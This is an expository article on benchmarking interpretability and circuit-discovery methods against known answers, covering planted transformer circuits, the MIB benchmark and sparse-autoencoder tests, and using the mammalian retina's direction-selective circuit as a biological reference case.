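Suppose neuron A drives B and C, which have no connection to each other. A's activity is 0, 1 or 2, equally often, and B and C each respond with its square: 0, 1 or 4. An analyst who assumes that the responses follow a straight line gets a best fit of 2A − 1/3, which is too low by 1/3 when A is 0 or 2 and too high by 2/3 when A is 1. These errors are the same for B and C, so the two neurons still look correlated after the analyst has allowed for A, and the analyst wrongly infers a connection between them. More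 data will not fix this, because the errors come from fitting a straight line to a curved response.

Das and Fiete (2020) found errors of this kind in a simulated ring of neurons, each with the same pattern of connections to the others. They kept this pattern fixed and varied the strength of all the connections together. According to a 2020 Medical Xpress report on their study, a wide range of inference methods reported connections between neurons that were strongly correlated but unconnected. The problem appeared when the connections were strong enough for the ring to sustain its own patterns of activity, and it persisted even with unlimited data from every neuron. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) attributes the problem to a mismatch between the real network and the statistical model, and describes this mismatch as inevitable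 in practice. The lab proposes briefly suppressing the network's activity and recording what happens just afterwards, before the usual patterns return. With enough of this data, even simple correlations could give better estimates than sophisticated methods applied to normal activity.

A newer method avoids some of the mismatch by relying on timing. Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, show that direct connections produce fast peaks in the correlation between two neurons, while indirect routes produce slower ones. At high frequencies the correlation is therefore approximately

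Cᵢⱼ ≈ VᵢⱼCⱼⱼ + CᵢᵢVⱼᵢ*

where Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between neurons i and j, Cᵢᵢ and Cⱼⱼ describe how each neuron's activity relates to its own past, Vᵢⱼ is the direct effect of j on i, and the asterisk marks a reversal in time. An analyst can solve this for the connections without knowing exactly how the neurons respond. In a simulation of 1,000 spiking neurons, Wakhloo and Mizera used 5.6 hours of recordings from only 200 of them to reconstruct the connections among those 200. The proof assumes that the neurons fire largely independently and that the network's overall state is steady. It therefore doesn't cover strong collective patterns like those in Das and Fiete's ring, though Wakhloo and Mizera suspect that the method will still work if such patterns change slowly enough.

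Researchers can train an artificial network to reproduce all the recordings and treat it as a copy of the circuit, instead of estimating connections one pair at a time. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues tested such copies on two simulated circuits, each with two areas, A and B, of 250 neurons apiece. In one circuit signals ran only from A to B, while in the other B also sent signals back. The researchers tuned the circuits so that their normal activity was almost identical, then switched area B on or off to see the effect on A. Optogenetics makes such experiments possible in animals by giving chosen cells channels that respond to light.

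A standard recurrent network copied the normal activity slightly better than a network with biological constraints did, but it was much worse at predicting the effects of perturbations, which were not in either network's training data. Its predictions of how often area A would become active were off by an average of 48.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the constrained network. Most of this difference came from two constraints. Each neuron had to either excite all its targets or inhibit them all, and inhibitory connections had to stay within one area.

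In recordings from mice that had learned to lick when they felt a touch on a whisker, the standard network again fitted normal activity better than the constrained network but predicted the effects of switching off brain areas less accurately. The gap in prediction was much smaller, with average errors of 21 percentage points for the standard network and 16 for the constrained one. Sourmpis and colleagues point out that the constraints were especially well suited to this test because the light acts on particular types of cell. Other perturbations might need different constraints. Even so, the results are a strong reason to test a proposed mechanism on interventions that were not used to find it.

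### Planted circuits

None of these networks came with a known algorithm. Tracr, a tool that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, supplies one by translating a program into the weights of a transformer. Programmers write in RASP, a small language whose operations match what a transformer can do. Tracr turns operations that work on each position in a text separately into feedforward layers, and operations that collect information from several positions into attention heads. Each variable in the program gets its own slots in the list of numbers that the layers pass along, and Tracr sets the weights so that each component reads the slots it needs and writes its result to other slots.

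For example, one program computes the fraction of letters so far that are x. Given "xaxx", it marks each letter as 1 if it is x and 0 if not, which gives 1, 0, 1, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position to get 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. A feedforward layer can do the marking, and an attention head that gives equal weight to every position so far can do the averaging. No training takes place, so the programmer knows what every part is for.

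However, the result is very different from a normal transformer. Most of its weights and activations are zero, and it has no superposition because every variable has its own dimensions. A tool could do well just by finding the nonzero parts, but that method would be useless in a language model.

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) kept the known programs but trained new transformers to carry them out. They assigned each step of a program to a component of the new network. During training, they ran both the program and the network on two inputs. They copied the result of one step from one run of the program into the other, and copied the output of the assigned component between the network's runs in the same way. They adjusted the weights so that the network's answer changed in the same way as the program's. In the example above, copying the marks from another text should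 make the network output the fractions for that text.

Under this procedure, components with no assigned step can still affect the answer. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues also copied activity into those components and penalized any change in the output. They trained the networks until they passed both tests every time on inputs held back from training. Components outside the planted circuit often had large effects without the extra penalty, but with it, replacing their activity with activity from another input or with an average had little or no effect. Setting some of them to zero did have an effect, so the planted circuits may be incomplete, though many researchers consider this test unreliable.

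The collection contains 86 small transformers, and Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare tools that search for circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by patching them and discards those that make little difference, did significantly better than three of the four other tools, including Subnetwork Probing, which learns which components it can remove. A randomly chosen ACDC result is better than a randomly chosen Subnetwork Probing result about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons found the two about equal, but they relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, which may be wrong.

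Simple gradient attribution did badly. A version with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the two inputs, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. The averaging corrects the zero estimate in the earlier example, where a unit passed on only the part of its signal above 1 and the signal rose from 0.5 to 3. At five evenly spaced points (0.75, 1.25, 1.75, 2.25 and 2.75) the gradients are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.8, and multiplying it by the signal's change of 2.5 gives 2, the actual change in the unit's output.

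The comparison may be somewhat unfair to gradient methods. Gupta and colleagues found unusually small gradients in their networks, possibly because the networks had been trained to perfect performance. The networks are also tiny and perform one task each, so they are a poor test of sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate large numbers of features.

### Scoring tools without a planted answer

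Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, wanted to compare tools on real language models, where nobody has planted anything. MIB stands for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. For circuits it measures faithfulness, on a scale where 0 means that the circuit does no better than a model with every component overwritten and 1 means that it matches the full model. Since a larger circuit can usually do better, MIB asks each tool for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a fraction k of the connections, the score is

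CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

where CMD stands for circuit-model distance and 0 is best.

Mueller and colleagues also trained one small transformer with a planted circuit, following the InterpBench method. In that model, they could check directly how often a tool ranked a true connection above a false one. In both columns below, the task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. GPT-2 is a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

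| Method | Planted circuit: true connection ranked above false one (1 is best) | GPT-2: distance from full model (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Simple gradient attribution | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

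Patching each connection separately gave the best result in GPT-2, but on the planted circuit it did worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow. They also note that testing connections one at a time can miss the effects of changing several together. Simple attribution, which did badly on the InterpBench networks, did fairly well here. A single planted circuit isn't enough to explain these differences, but the table shows that a tool can score very well on faithfulness in one model and fail to find a known circuit for the same task in another.

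The second half of MIB tests whether a tool can find where a model stores a particular intermediate result, such as the carry in an addition. While the model adds 17 and 25, a researcher takes the activity at the place where the tool located the carry and replaces it with the activity at the same place from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the tool has found the right place and the model adds with a carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The table gives the percentage of such swaps that had the predicted effect, averaged over layers and test sets.

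| Intermediate result | Model | Directions trained for the purpose | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features | All neurons in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, multiple choice | Gemma-2 | 95 | 89 | 76 | 62 |
| Position of the answer, multiple choice | Gemma-2 | 79 | 56 | 48 | 43 |
| Carry, addition | Llama-3.1 | 52 | 52 | 41 | 35 |
| Continent of a named city | Gemma-2 | 75 | 63 | 64 | 48 |

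Features from sparse autoencoders were generally no better than ordinary neurons, and often worse. This comparison is meaningful because the same procedure selected the features and the neurons. Comparing the features with the directions in the first column is less fair, because those directions were learned from the proposed algorithm. The autoencoders were also ready-made, so other autoencoders might do better.

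The low scores for the carry are harder to interpret. The tools may have failed to find it, or the model may add without one, since Mueller and colleagues only hypothesized that it uses a carry. If the carry were part of a planted circuit, a low score would mean that the tools had missed it.

### Sparse autoencoders tested on known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on synthetic data in which features occurred independently of one another. This is unrealistic, because features are not independent in real text. For example, a model is unlikely to represent "golden retriever" without also representing "dog".

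*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test. It has 16,384 features in a 768-dimensional space, with about 34 active at a time. Many are arranged in trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is, and features with the same parent are never active together. The recommended autoencoder has only 4,096 units, so it can match at most a quarter of the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect real models to have more features than any autoencoder has units. To score an autoencoder, they pair each unit with a different true feature and average how closely their directions match.

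None of the five autoencoder designs tested was perfect, and how well a design reconstructed the data was a poor guide to whether it found the true features. The Matryoshka autoencoder was best at finding them but reconstructed the data poorly. It requires its first few units to reconstruct the activity alone, then a larger group, and so on, which encourages it to learn general features first. Matching Pursuit autoencoders repeatedly choose the unit that best fits the activity still unexplained. They reconstructed the data well, but partly by using chance overlaps between features, without learning the features themselves.

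The choice of synthetic data also affects which design performs best. Matryoshka was one of the three designs that found only 7 to 9% of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' data, which had no family trees. It probably does better on data with the structure it was designed for, but nobody knows how closely either dataset resembles the inside of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a minimum requirement. Its data satisfy the main assumption behind sparse autoencoders, that features are directions which add together, so a design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model, while passing is much weaker evidence that a design will work.

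*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same synthetic features to test whether the proxy scores rise when an autoencoder finds more of the true features. It lists three scores that researchers can check this way. The list does not include scores for how well a written label describes a feature, presumably because a random direction has no meaning to describe.

The comparison with partly random autoencoders on real models needs a qualification, because the version that nearly matched normal autoencoders still had considerable room to learn. Its decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction can meet this condition and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature at right angles to its starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

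Korznikov and colleagues also tested decoders whose directions stayed completely random. In one comparison, these decoders reconstructed the model's activity less accurately, explaining 58% of its variation against 85% for a normal autoencoder. They scored about 0.6 on targeted editing, against 0.73. But both scored 0.70 at predicting a concept from a single unit. With more than 70,000 units to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. So this prediction test apparently can't detect even a completely random decoder, though reconstruction and editing can.

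### Several explanations that fit

There may not be one right answer, though all these tests assume there is. A network that computes XOR with two hidden units shows why. Unit 1 adds the two inputs. Unit 2 multiplies that sum by 3, subtracts 2, and replaces any negative result with 0. The output is twice unit 1's value, minus unit 2's value.

| Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
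| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

To describe this network in terms of logic, a researcher has to decide when each unit counts as "on". If unit 1 is on above 0 and unit 2 is on above 1, then unit 1 means "at least one input is 1" and unit 2 means "both inputs are 1". The output is then "at least one, but not both". But the researcher could just as well count unit 1 as on above 1 and unit 2 as on above 0, in which case unit 1 means "both" and unit 2 means "at least one". The two explanations give the units opposite roles, and both are correct for every possible input.

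In this case patching can distinguish between the two explanations. If the researcher copies unit 1's value of 2 into a run where only one input is 1, the output becomes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, which is closer to the 1 that the first explanation predicts than to the 0 that the second predicts.

Redundancy is harder to deal with. A larger network could compute XOR with four hidden units that detect "at least one", "both", "only the first" and "only the second". It subtracts the output of "both" from the sum of the other three, and answers 1 if the result is more than a half. Of the 15 ways to keep one or more of these units and set the rest to zero, six still compute XOR. The two smallest working sets are "at least one" with "both", and "only the first" with "only the second". They have no units in common and use different algorithms, but they are the same size, so a researcher can't choose between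 them by preferring the simpler explanation. In a network this small, the researcher could report that both algorithms are present. The full list of weights is always a unique description, but an explanation has to leave most of it out, and more than one way of doing that can pass the usual tests.

Méloux and colleagues found that this happens in trained networks too. They applied a stricter test to the XOR network in which they had counted 85 working circuits. The test swaps activity between runs, much like the one in MIB. They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to match them to the network.

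Méloux and colleagues then repeated the experiment with other logic functions and network sizes. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit-based explanations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number that passed the swapping test from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one explanation that passed the swapping test. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

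InterpBench's training method reduces this problem by penalizing components outside the planted circuit for affecting the answer, which discourages spare routes. The method fixes which component carries out each step of the program, but training still determines how the component does so. If a tool describes the inside of a component, there is therefore no planted answer to check its description against.

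## Direction selectivity in the mammalian retina

Nobody planted the mechanisms in an animal's nervous system, so biologists have to find the reference answer by experiment. They have made good progress on a motion-detecting circuit in the retina, the thin sheet of neurons at the back of the eye. Photoreceptors, which respond to light, send signals to bipolar cells, and bipolar cells send them on to ganglion cells, whose fibres run to the brain. Two other classes of neuron, horizontal cells and amacrine cells, carry signals sideways. Calbiague‐Garcia, Varro and colleagues (2025), in *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop*, count about 120 types of cell in the mouse retina. Around 60 of these are amacrine cells, and most of their roles are still poorly understood.

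Some ganglion cells are direction selective, meaning they fire vigorously when an object moves one way across their part of the visual field and hardly at all when it moves the opposite way. The direction that produces the strong response is the cell's preferred direction, and the opposite is its null direction.

### Barlow and Levick's model

Barlow and Levick (1965), in *The mechanism of directionally selective units in rabbit's retina*, recorded the spikes of direction-selective cells in rabbits. They first ruled out blur in the eye's optics as the cause of the selectivity, because two cells in the same part of the retina could prefer opposite directions. They also ruled out differences in response time, because a cell responded about equally fast to flashes anywhere in its receptive field, the patch of the visual field in which light makes it fire.

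They then hid a moving edge behind a card with a narrow slit. The ten cells they tested could distinguish the two directions through slits only 6 to 24 arcminutes wide (there are 60 arcminutes in a degree), although a receptive field is several degrees across. The slit's position in the field also made little difference. Each cell therefore seemed to draw on many copies of the same small motion detector, perhaps a dozen or more.

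To find out how one copy works, Barlow and Levick replaced the moving edge with two narrow lights, A and B, and switched them in either order. The signals from the two lights might reinforce each other in the preferred order, as in the correlation detector that Werner Reichardt had proposed for insects, or one might suppress the other in the null order. The table gives the average number of spikes when the lights went off, and its last column gives a measure of selectivity explained below.

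| Distance between lights (arcminutes) | A alone plus B alone | Null order | Preferred order | Direction selectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.0 | 1.8 | 17.7 | 0.82 |
| 17 | 13.2 | 3.2 | 19.8 | 0.72 |
| 34 | 16.4 | 4.6 | 14.9 | 0.53 |
| 66 | 14.0 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 0.15 |

The null order always produced far fewer spikes than the two lights did separately, which is strong evidence of suppression. At the two smallest distances, the preferred order produced somewhat more, so there was also some reinforcement, which Barlow and Levick considered less important than suppression.

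Suppression also explained two odd observations. A spot moving steadily in the null direction produced no spikes, but if it paused halfway, the cell fired a burst when the spot started moving again. Very slow movement in the null direction could also make the cell fire. Both results make sense if each point the spot crosses sends short-lived inhibition ahead to the next point.

The resulting model needs only two neighbouring points. Point A excites the cell at once, and point B inhibits it one time step later:

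response(t) = max(0, A(t) − B(t − 1))

Here A(t) is 1 at the step when the spot reaches A and 0 otherwise, and likewise for B. The preferred direction is from A to B.

| Time step | A to B: excitation | A to B: inhibition | A to B: response | B to A: excitation | B to A: inhibition | B to A: response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

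When the spot moves from A to B, excitation arrives at step 1 and inhibition arrives too late to cancel it, at step 3, so the total response is 1. When the spot moves from B to A, excitation and inhibition coincide at step 2 and the response is 0. If the spot pauses at B and reaches A only at step 3, the inhibition has already passed and the cell responds, as the rabbit's cells did. The model also works without a delay if inhibition lasts longer than excitation.

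The usual measure of selectivity is the direction selectivity index,

DSI = (P − N) / (P + N)

where P is the response to motion in the preferred direction and N the response in the null direction. It is 1 for a cell that never responds to null motion, like the one in the example, and 0 for a cell that responds equally to both. Some researchers divide by P alone. Others use a vector sum, in which they treat the response to each direction as an arrow, add the arrows, and divide the length of the result by the sum of all the responses. These versions can give very different numbers. Suppose a cell fires 10, 8, 5, 3, 2, 3, 5 and 8 spikes for eight evenly spaced directions. It scores 0.67 on the usual index, 0.80 if the divisor is P alone, and 0.34 on the vector sum. Chen, Pei and colleagues (2016), in *Stimulus-dependent recruitment of lateral inhibition underlies retinal direction selectivity*,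 reported both an index and a vector sum for one group of mouse cells, and got 0.69 and 0.44. A benchmark that pools results from several laboratories would have to recalculate them all in the same way.

Barlow and Levick also tentatively suggested that horizontal cells carry the inhibition to bipolar cells, and were "pleasantly surprised" that known cells fitted the roles so well. This turned out to be wrong. The inhibition comes mainly from a type of amacrine cell and acts on the ganglion cell itself. A tool that correctly identified the amacrine cell would have been marked wrong if scored against their wiring diagram.

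### From the bipolar cell to the ganglion cell

The starburst amacrine cell is named after the thin branches that spread from its body in all directions. Bipolar cells excite it, and in mice they do so mostly along the inner two thirds of each branch. The outer parts of the branches release GABA, which inhibits ganglion cells, and acetylcholine, which excites them. Each branch responds more strongly to motion from the cell body toward the tip than to motion the other way. The branches of a single starburst cell therefore have many different preferred directions.

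Consider a ganglion cell that prefers motion to the right, and a bar that moves to the left:

1. The bar first reaches a starburst cell whose body lies to the right of the ganglion cell. Bipolar cells there excite it.
2. The bar then follows one of the starburst cell's branches outward, to the left, and excitation builds up near the tip.
3. The tip releases GABA onto the ganglion cell.
4. The bar reaches the bipolar cells that excite the ganglion cell directly, but the inhibition cancels most of their effect.

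When the bar moves right, it travels inward along the same branch, so the tip releases little GABA and the ganglion cell fires. Rightward motion strongly activates the branches that point right, but these make few inhibitory connections with this ganglion cell and mostly inhibit ganglion cells that prefer leftward motion. *Differential Expression Analysis Identifies Candidate Synaptogenic Molecules for Wiring Direction-Selective Circuits* (Tworig, Morrie et al., 2024) describes four subtypes of these ganglion cells, each of which prefers a different direction and receives its input mainly from a different set of starburst branches.

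### The evidence for starburst cells

Removing starburst cells led two groups to opposite conclusions. He and Masland (1997), in *Retinal direction selectivity after targeted laser-ablation of starburst amacrine cells*, killed labelled starburst cells with a laser while recording from direction-selective ganglion cells. They found no sign that starburst cells on one side of a ganglion cell mattered more than those on the other. They concluded that starburst cells strengthen responses to motion in general, and that direction selectivity probably comes from another type of amacrine cell.

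In 2001, another group killed starburst cells with a toxin attached to an antibody. This time the ganglion cells lost their direction selectivity, and the animals lost a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene. *Two mechanisms for direction selectivity* (Wu, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes the same two losses in mice and rabbits. The earlier laser experiment had probably left too many starburst cells alive. Their branches overlap heavily, so the survivors may have supplied enough inhibition to keep the ganglion cells direction selective.

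Even complete ablation shows only that ganglion cells need starburst cells. The result would have been the same if some other cell had computed the direction and starburst cells had merely passed it on. In 2002, Euler, Detwiler and Denk measured calcium, which triggers transmitter release, inside individual starburst branches. The signals were larger for outward motion, so direction selectivity is already present in the starburst cell. Chen and colleagues later found that calcium near the tips of the branches that respond to brightening rose about five times as much for outward motion as for inward.

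Fried and colleagues (2002), in *Mechanisms and circuitry underlying directional selectivity in the retina*, found that starburst branches inhibit a ganglion cell if they point in its null direction, but not if they point in its preferred direction. Chen and colleagues put one electrode in a starburst cell and another in a ganglion cell, and stimulated the starburst cell. Starburst cells on the null side, the side from which null motion arrives, produced an average inhibitory current of 248 picoamperes in the ganglion cell, compared with 43 picoamperes for those on the opposite side.

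Briggman and colleagues confirmed the pattern anatomically in 2011. They found the preferred directions of ganglion cells by calcium imaging, then traced the wiring of the same piece of retina with an electron microscope. *Rapid multi-directed cholinergic transmission in the central nervous system* reports that about 90% of the large contacts from starburst branches came from cells on the null side. This is unusually good evidence because two very different methods gave consistent results, and neither depends on a theory of how the circuit computes direction.

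The map of contacts doesn't fully explain how starburst cells excite ganglion cells. Starburst cells on every side of a ganglion cell excite it with acetylcholine, even though most of the contacts come from one side. One suggestion is that acetylcholine spreads through the surrounding fluid and reaches ganglion cells without direct contact. If so, even a perfect map of the contacts would leave out an important connection.

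Most of this evidence comes from mice and rabbits, and for decades it was unclear whether primate retinas detect direction. *Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina* (Kim, Peterson and colleagues, 2022) reports a direction-selective ganglion cell in macaques, with an average direction selectivity index of 0.82 across 26 cells. This type makes up only about 1.5% of the ganglion cells in the peripheral retina, while the four corresponding types in other mammals make up about 12%. Macaques also have starburst cells, but their bipolar inputs are arranged somewhat differently. A reference answer therefore needs to specify the species.

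### Why a branch prefers outward motion

Biologists still disagree about what makes a starburst branch prefer outward motion. One explanation depends only on the branch's electrical properties. A thin branch behaves like a leaky cable, in which signals weaken as they travel and take time to arrive. Suppose a branch has two inputs 100 micrometres apart, the outer one at the tip, and a signal takes 50 milliseconds to travel between them. A small spot moves at the same speed, 2,000 micrometres a second. If it moves outward, the signal from the inner input arrives at the tip just as the spot reaches the outer input, and the two signals add up. If it moves inward, the inner signal starts 50 milliseconds after the outer one and takes another 50 to reach the tip, so the two arrive 100 milliseconds apart and hardly overlap.

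In Wu and colleagues' computer model of a macaque starburst cell, this effect was strongest at around 2,000 micrometres a second, and it worked best for small, fast objects. With only one kind of bipolar input and a speed of 5,000 micrometres a second, a bar 200 micrometres wide gave an index of 0.22, but one 500 micrometres wide gave only 0.04, because a wide bar keeps all the inputs active long enough to overlap whichever way it moves. (These figures use P alone as the divisor.) Calcium channels, which open only above a certain voltage, can amplify a small difference. In one simulation they raised the index from 0.28 to 0.78, but with other arrangements of the inputs, the channels opened for motion in both directions or in neither.

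Another explanation is that neighbouring starburst cells inhibit each other. When a bar moves to the right, branches that point right respond strongly and inhibit those that point left, which increases the difference between their responses. Chen and colleagues tested this in mice with two genetic changes. One stopped starburst cells from releasing GABA, which removed the inhibition between them. The other removed the GABA receptors from starburst cells, which also blocked direct inhibition from other amacrine cells. The researchers measured the effects separately in ON starburst cells, which respond when light gets brighter, and OFF cells, which respond when it gets darker. The table gives the index for a bright bar moving over a plain dark background.

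| Starburst cells | ON branches | OFF branches |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Release no GABA | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Have no GABA receptors | 0.71 | 0.55 |

Inhibition between starburst cells was not essential here, and OFF branches were slightly more selective without it. OFF branches did need inhibition from other amacrine cells, while ON branches seemed to need no direct inhibition. But when Chen and colleagues used a noisy background, the ON pathway needed inhibition too. An experimenter who tested only plain backgrounds would have wrongly concluded that inhibition doesn't matter for the ON pathway.

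A third possibility, known as space-time wiring, involves the bipolar cells. Anatomists found that a starburst branch receives input from different types of bipolar cell near the cell body than it does further out. If the inner inputs are sustained and the outer ones brief, a bar moving outward starts the sustained inputs first, and they are still active when the brief ones respond. A bar moving inward starts the brief inputs first, and they end before the sustained ones begin.

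*Spatiotemporal properties of glutamate input support direction selectivity in the dendrites* (Srivastava, de Rosenroll and colleagues, 2022) tested whether differences in input along the branches of mouse starburst cells help make the branches direction-selective. The cells were given a protein that glows when it detects glutamate, the chemical that bipolar cells release. During a two-second flash, the later part of the signal was about 33% as strong as the peak for inputs near the cell body, but only 16% for those further out. In a computer model with these inputs, branches preferred outward motion, and swapping the inner and outer inputs reversed the preference. However, the arrangement helped mainly at speeds below 500 micrometres a second, whereas real branches are selective at up to about 2,000. It also may not matter for every stimulus, since the difference between inner and outer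 inputs largely disappeared when the light flickered randomly.

In *Heterogeneous presynaptic receptive fields contribute to directional tuning in starburst amacrine cells*, Gaynes, Budoff and colleagues (2023) found that a flash is also a poor guide to how these cells respond to motion. They recorded glutamate signals during flashes and moving bars, and sorted the signals into groups. The groups that responded slowest to a flash responded earliest to a moving bar, probably because their wide receptive fields let them respond to the bar before it reached them.

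Gaynes and colleagues then used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and alters the best of many candidate models, to find out how much direction selectivity such inputs could produce. The best arrangement of the recorded inputs gave the model a selectivity of 0.17 for ON cells and 0.21 for OFF cells, compared with 0.05 and 0.07 when the inputs were identical everywhere. The arrangement can therefore triple selectivity, but Chen and colleagues measured roughly 0.7 in real branches. When the algorithm generated its own inputs, selectivity reached only 0.37, so even ideal timing doesn't seem to be enough to explain the measured value.

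The three explanations are compatible, and most plausibly all contribute under different conditions. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, the timing of bipolar inputs matters most for large, slow objects, and the cable effect matters most for small, fast ones. Nobody has measured how much each mechanism contributes in a living retina across the full range of natural scenes.

### Direction selectivity without directional starburst cells

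In *Retinal direction selectivity in the absence of asymmetric starburst amacrine cell responses*, Hanson, Sethuramanujam and colleagues (2019) tested in mice whether ganglion cells inherit their direction selectivity from starburst branches, and so would lose it when the branches did. They started with animals whose starburst cells lacked GABA receptors, so these cells could not inhibit one another. They also gave the starburst cells a light-sensitive channel, blocked the signals from photoreceptors and bipolar cells with drugs, and activated the starburst cells directly with light about 1,000 times brighter.

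Hanson and colleagues used a vector-sum index to measure how directional the inhibition reaching the ganglion cells was. The index was 0.33 in normal mice and 0.28 without inhibition between starburst cells. The inhibition also remained clearly directional when the researchers blocked only the bipolar inputs. When they removed both sources of selectivity, the index fell to 0.07, so the inhibition was almost equally strong for every direction of motion. Removing only one source had hidden its importance because the other remained. The cable effect apparently contributed little here, though the researchers warn that direct stimulation may not engage it normally.

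The ganglion cells should now have received strong inhibition whichever way the bar moved. But the seven cells tested were about as selective as before and kept the same preferred directions, although their bursts of spikes were shorter.

Hanson and colleagues explain this by timing. Acetylcholine reaches a ganglion cell from starburst cells on all sides, but GABA comes mainly from the null side. A bar moving in the preferred direction first reaches starburst cells that supply acetylcholine but little GABA, so excitation arrives first and the cell fires. A bar moving in the null direction first reaches cells that supply both, so excitation and inhibition arrive together. This closely resembles the worked example above, in which inhibition is equally strong in both directions and only its timing differs.

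Measurements in normal retinas support this account. For a bar moving at 1,000 micrometres a second, blocking the acetylcholine receptors delayed excitation by about 26 milliseconds and largely removed its lead over inhibition in the preferred direction. In a simulated ganglion cell with inhibition always twice as strong as excitation, the recorded timing differences were enough to produce direction selectivity at all but the slowest speed.

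In a normal retina, the two effects seem to dominate at different moments. The first spikes probably depend more on timing. They are more sharply tuned, but the direction they indicate varies by about 16 degrees from trial to trial. Around the peak of the response, the strength of inhibition probably matters more. The tuning is broader then, but the indicated direction varies by only about 8 degrees. Timing may therefore provide a quick estimate of direction, and the strength of inhibition may provide a more reliable one slightly later.

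The experiment used only seven cells and very unnatural stimulation, so it shows that timing can be sufficient but not how much the retina normally relies on it. Other researchers have found strong direction selectivity without an obvious difference in timing, and an earlier modelling study concluded that timing contributes very little once the strength of inhibition varies with direction. The circuit may also differ between species, because in rabbits acetylcholine does not seem to give excitation the same head start.

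### A reference answer for the retina

The table applies the four kinds of knowledge from the doorbell example to the best-studied version of the circuit, that of the mouse.

| Kind of knowledge | Reference answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Certain ganglion cells signal the direction of motion, for both bright and dark objects | Settled |
| Wiring | Bipolar cells excite starburst and ganglion cells; starburst branches inhibit the ganglion cells whose null direction they point in | Settled for GABA; disputed for how acetylcholine reaches its targets |
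| Algorithm | Inhibition cancels excitation during null motion and is too weak or too late during preferred motion | Cancellation settled; the relative importance of strength and timing disputed |
| Physical mechanism | Branch tips release GABA, mainly during outward motion | Release settled; the reason for the outward preference disputed |

The disputed entries shouldn't count for or against a tool. If a tool reported that the cable effect matters most, nobody could mark the answer right or wrong.

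Researchers have tried ablation extensively on the real circuit, with mixed results. Complete ablation correctly identified starburst cells as necessary, but partial ablation and several attempts to remove one component at a time pointed to the wrong conclusion. Hanson and colleagues note that, over some forty years, many studies blocked acetylcholine receptors, saw no loss of direction selectivity, and concluded that acetylcholine was not central to it. An automated ablation tool that tested components singly would probably make the same mistake. It would do better if it also tested pairs, on several backgrounds and at several speeds, but this requires many more experiments. Ten components require 10 single and 45 double ablations, and repeating each on four backgrounds at five speeds takes 1,100 tests.

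**Gradient attribution.** A piece of retina has no gradients to calculate, so this method needs a model of the circuit, such as a network trained to reproduce retinal recordings. How it would fare is an inference from the worked example. Suppose inhibition is twice as strong as excitation, as in Hanson and colleagues' simulation:

response = max(0, A − 2B)

where B is now the inhibition that arrives at that moment. During null motion both A and B are 1, so the response is 0. Without inhibition it would be 1, which means that the true effect of inhibition is −1. But a slight change in B leaves the response at 0, so the gradient is zero and simple attribution gives inhibition no credit. During preferred motion it also gives inhibition no credit, correctly this time, because none has arrived when the cell responds. The tool would therefore miss the most important part of the algorithm. Integrated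 gradients would correct the error, because the gradient averages −1 as B rises from 0 to 1.

**Sparse autoencoders.** This assessment is also an inference. An autoencoder trained on recordings from many ganglion cells should find features such as "leftward motion", and the reference answer could confirm them. But this would be an easy test, because each of these cells already has a single preferred direction, with little superposition to undo. Starburst cells would be harder, because if the recordings contained only one number per cell, such as the voltage at the cell body, the opposite preferences of different branches could largely cancel out. In Wu and colleagues' model, the voltage at the cell body was almost the same for both directions of a moving bar. The autoencoder would need separate recordings from each branch, and a researcher who didn't already know the circuit might not think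 to make them.

As with the microprocessor, a correct list of features would not identify the algorithm. In the retinas that Hanson and colleagues altered, the inhibition behind the ganglion cells' tuning was no longer directional, but the tuning was nearly the same as in normal retinas. An autoencoder would therefore probably find much the same features in both.

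## Motion detection in the fly

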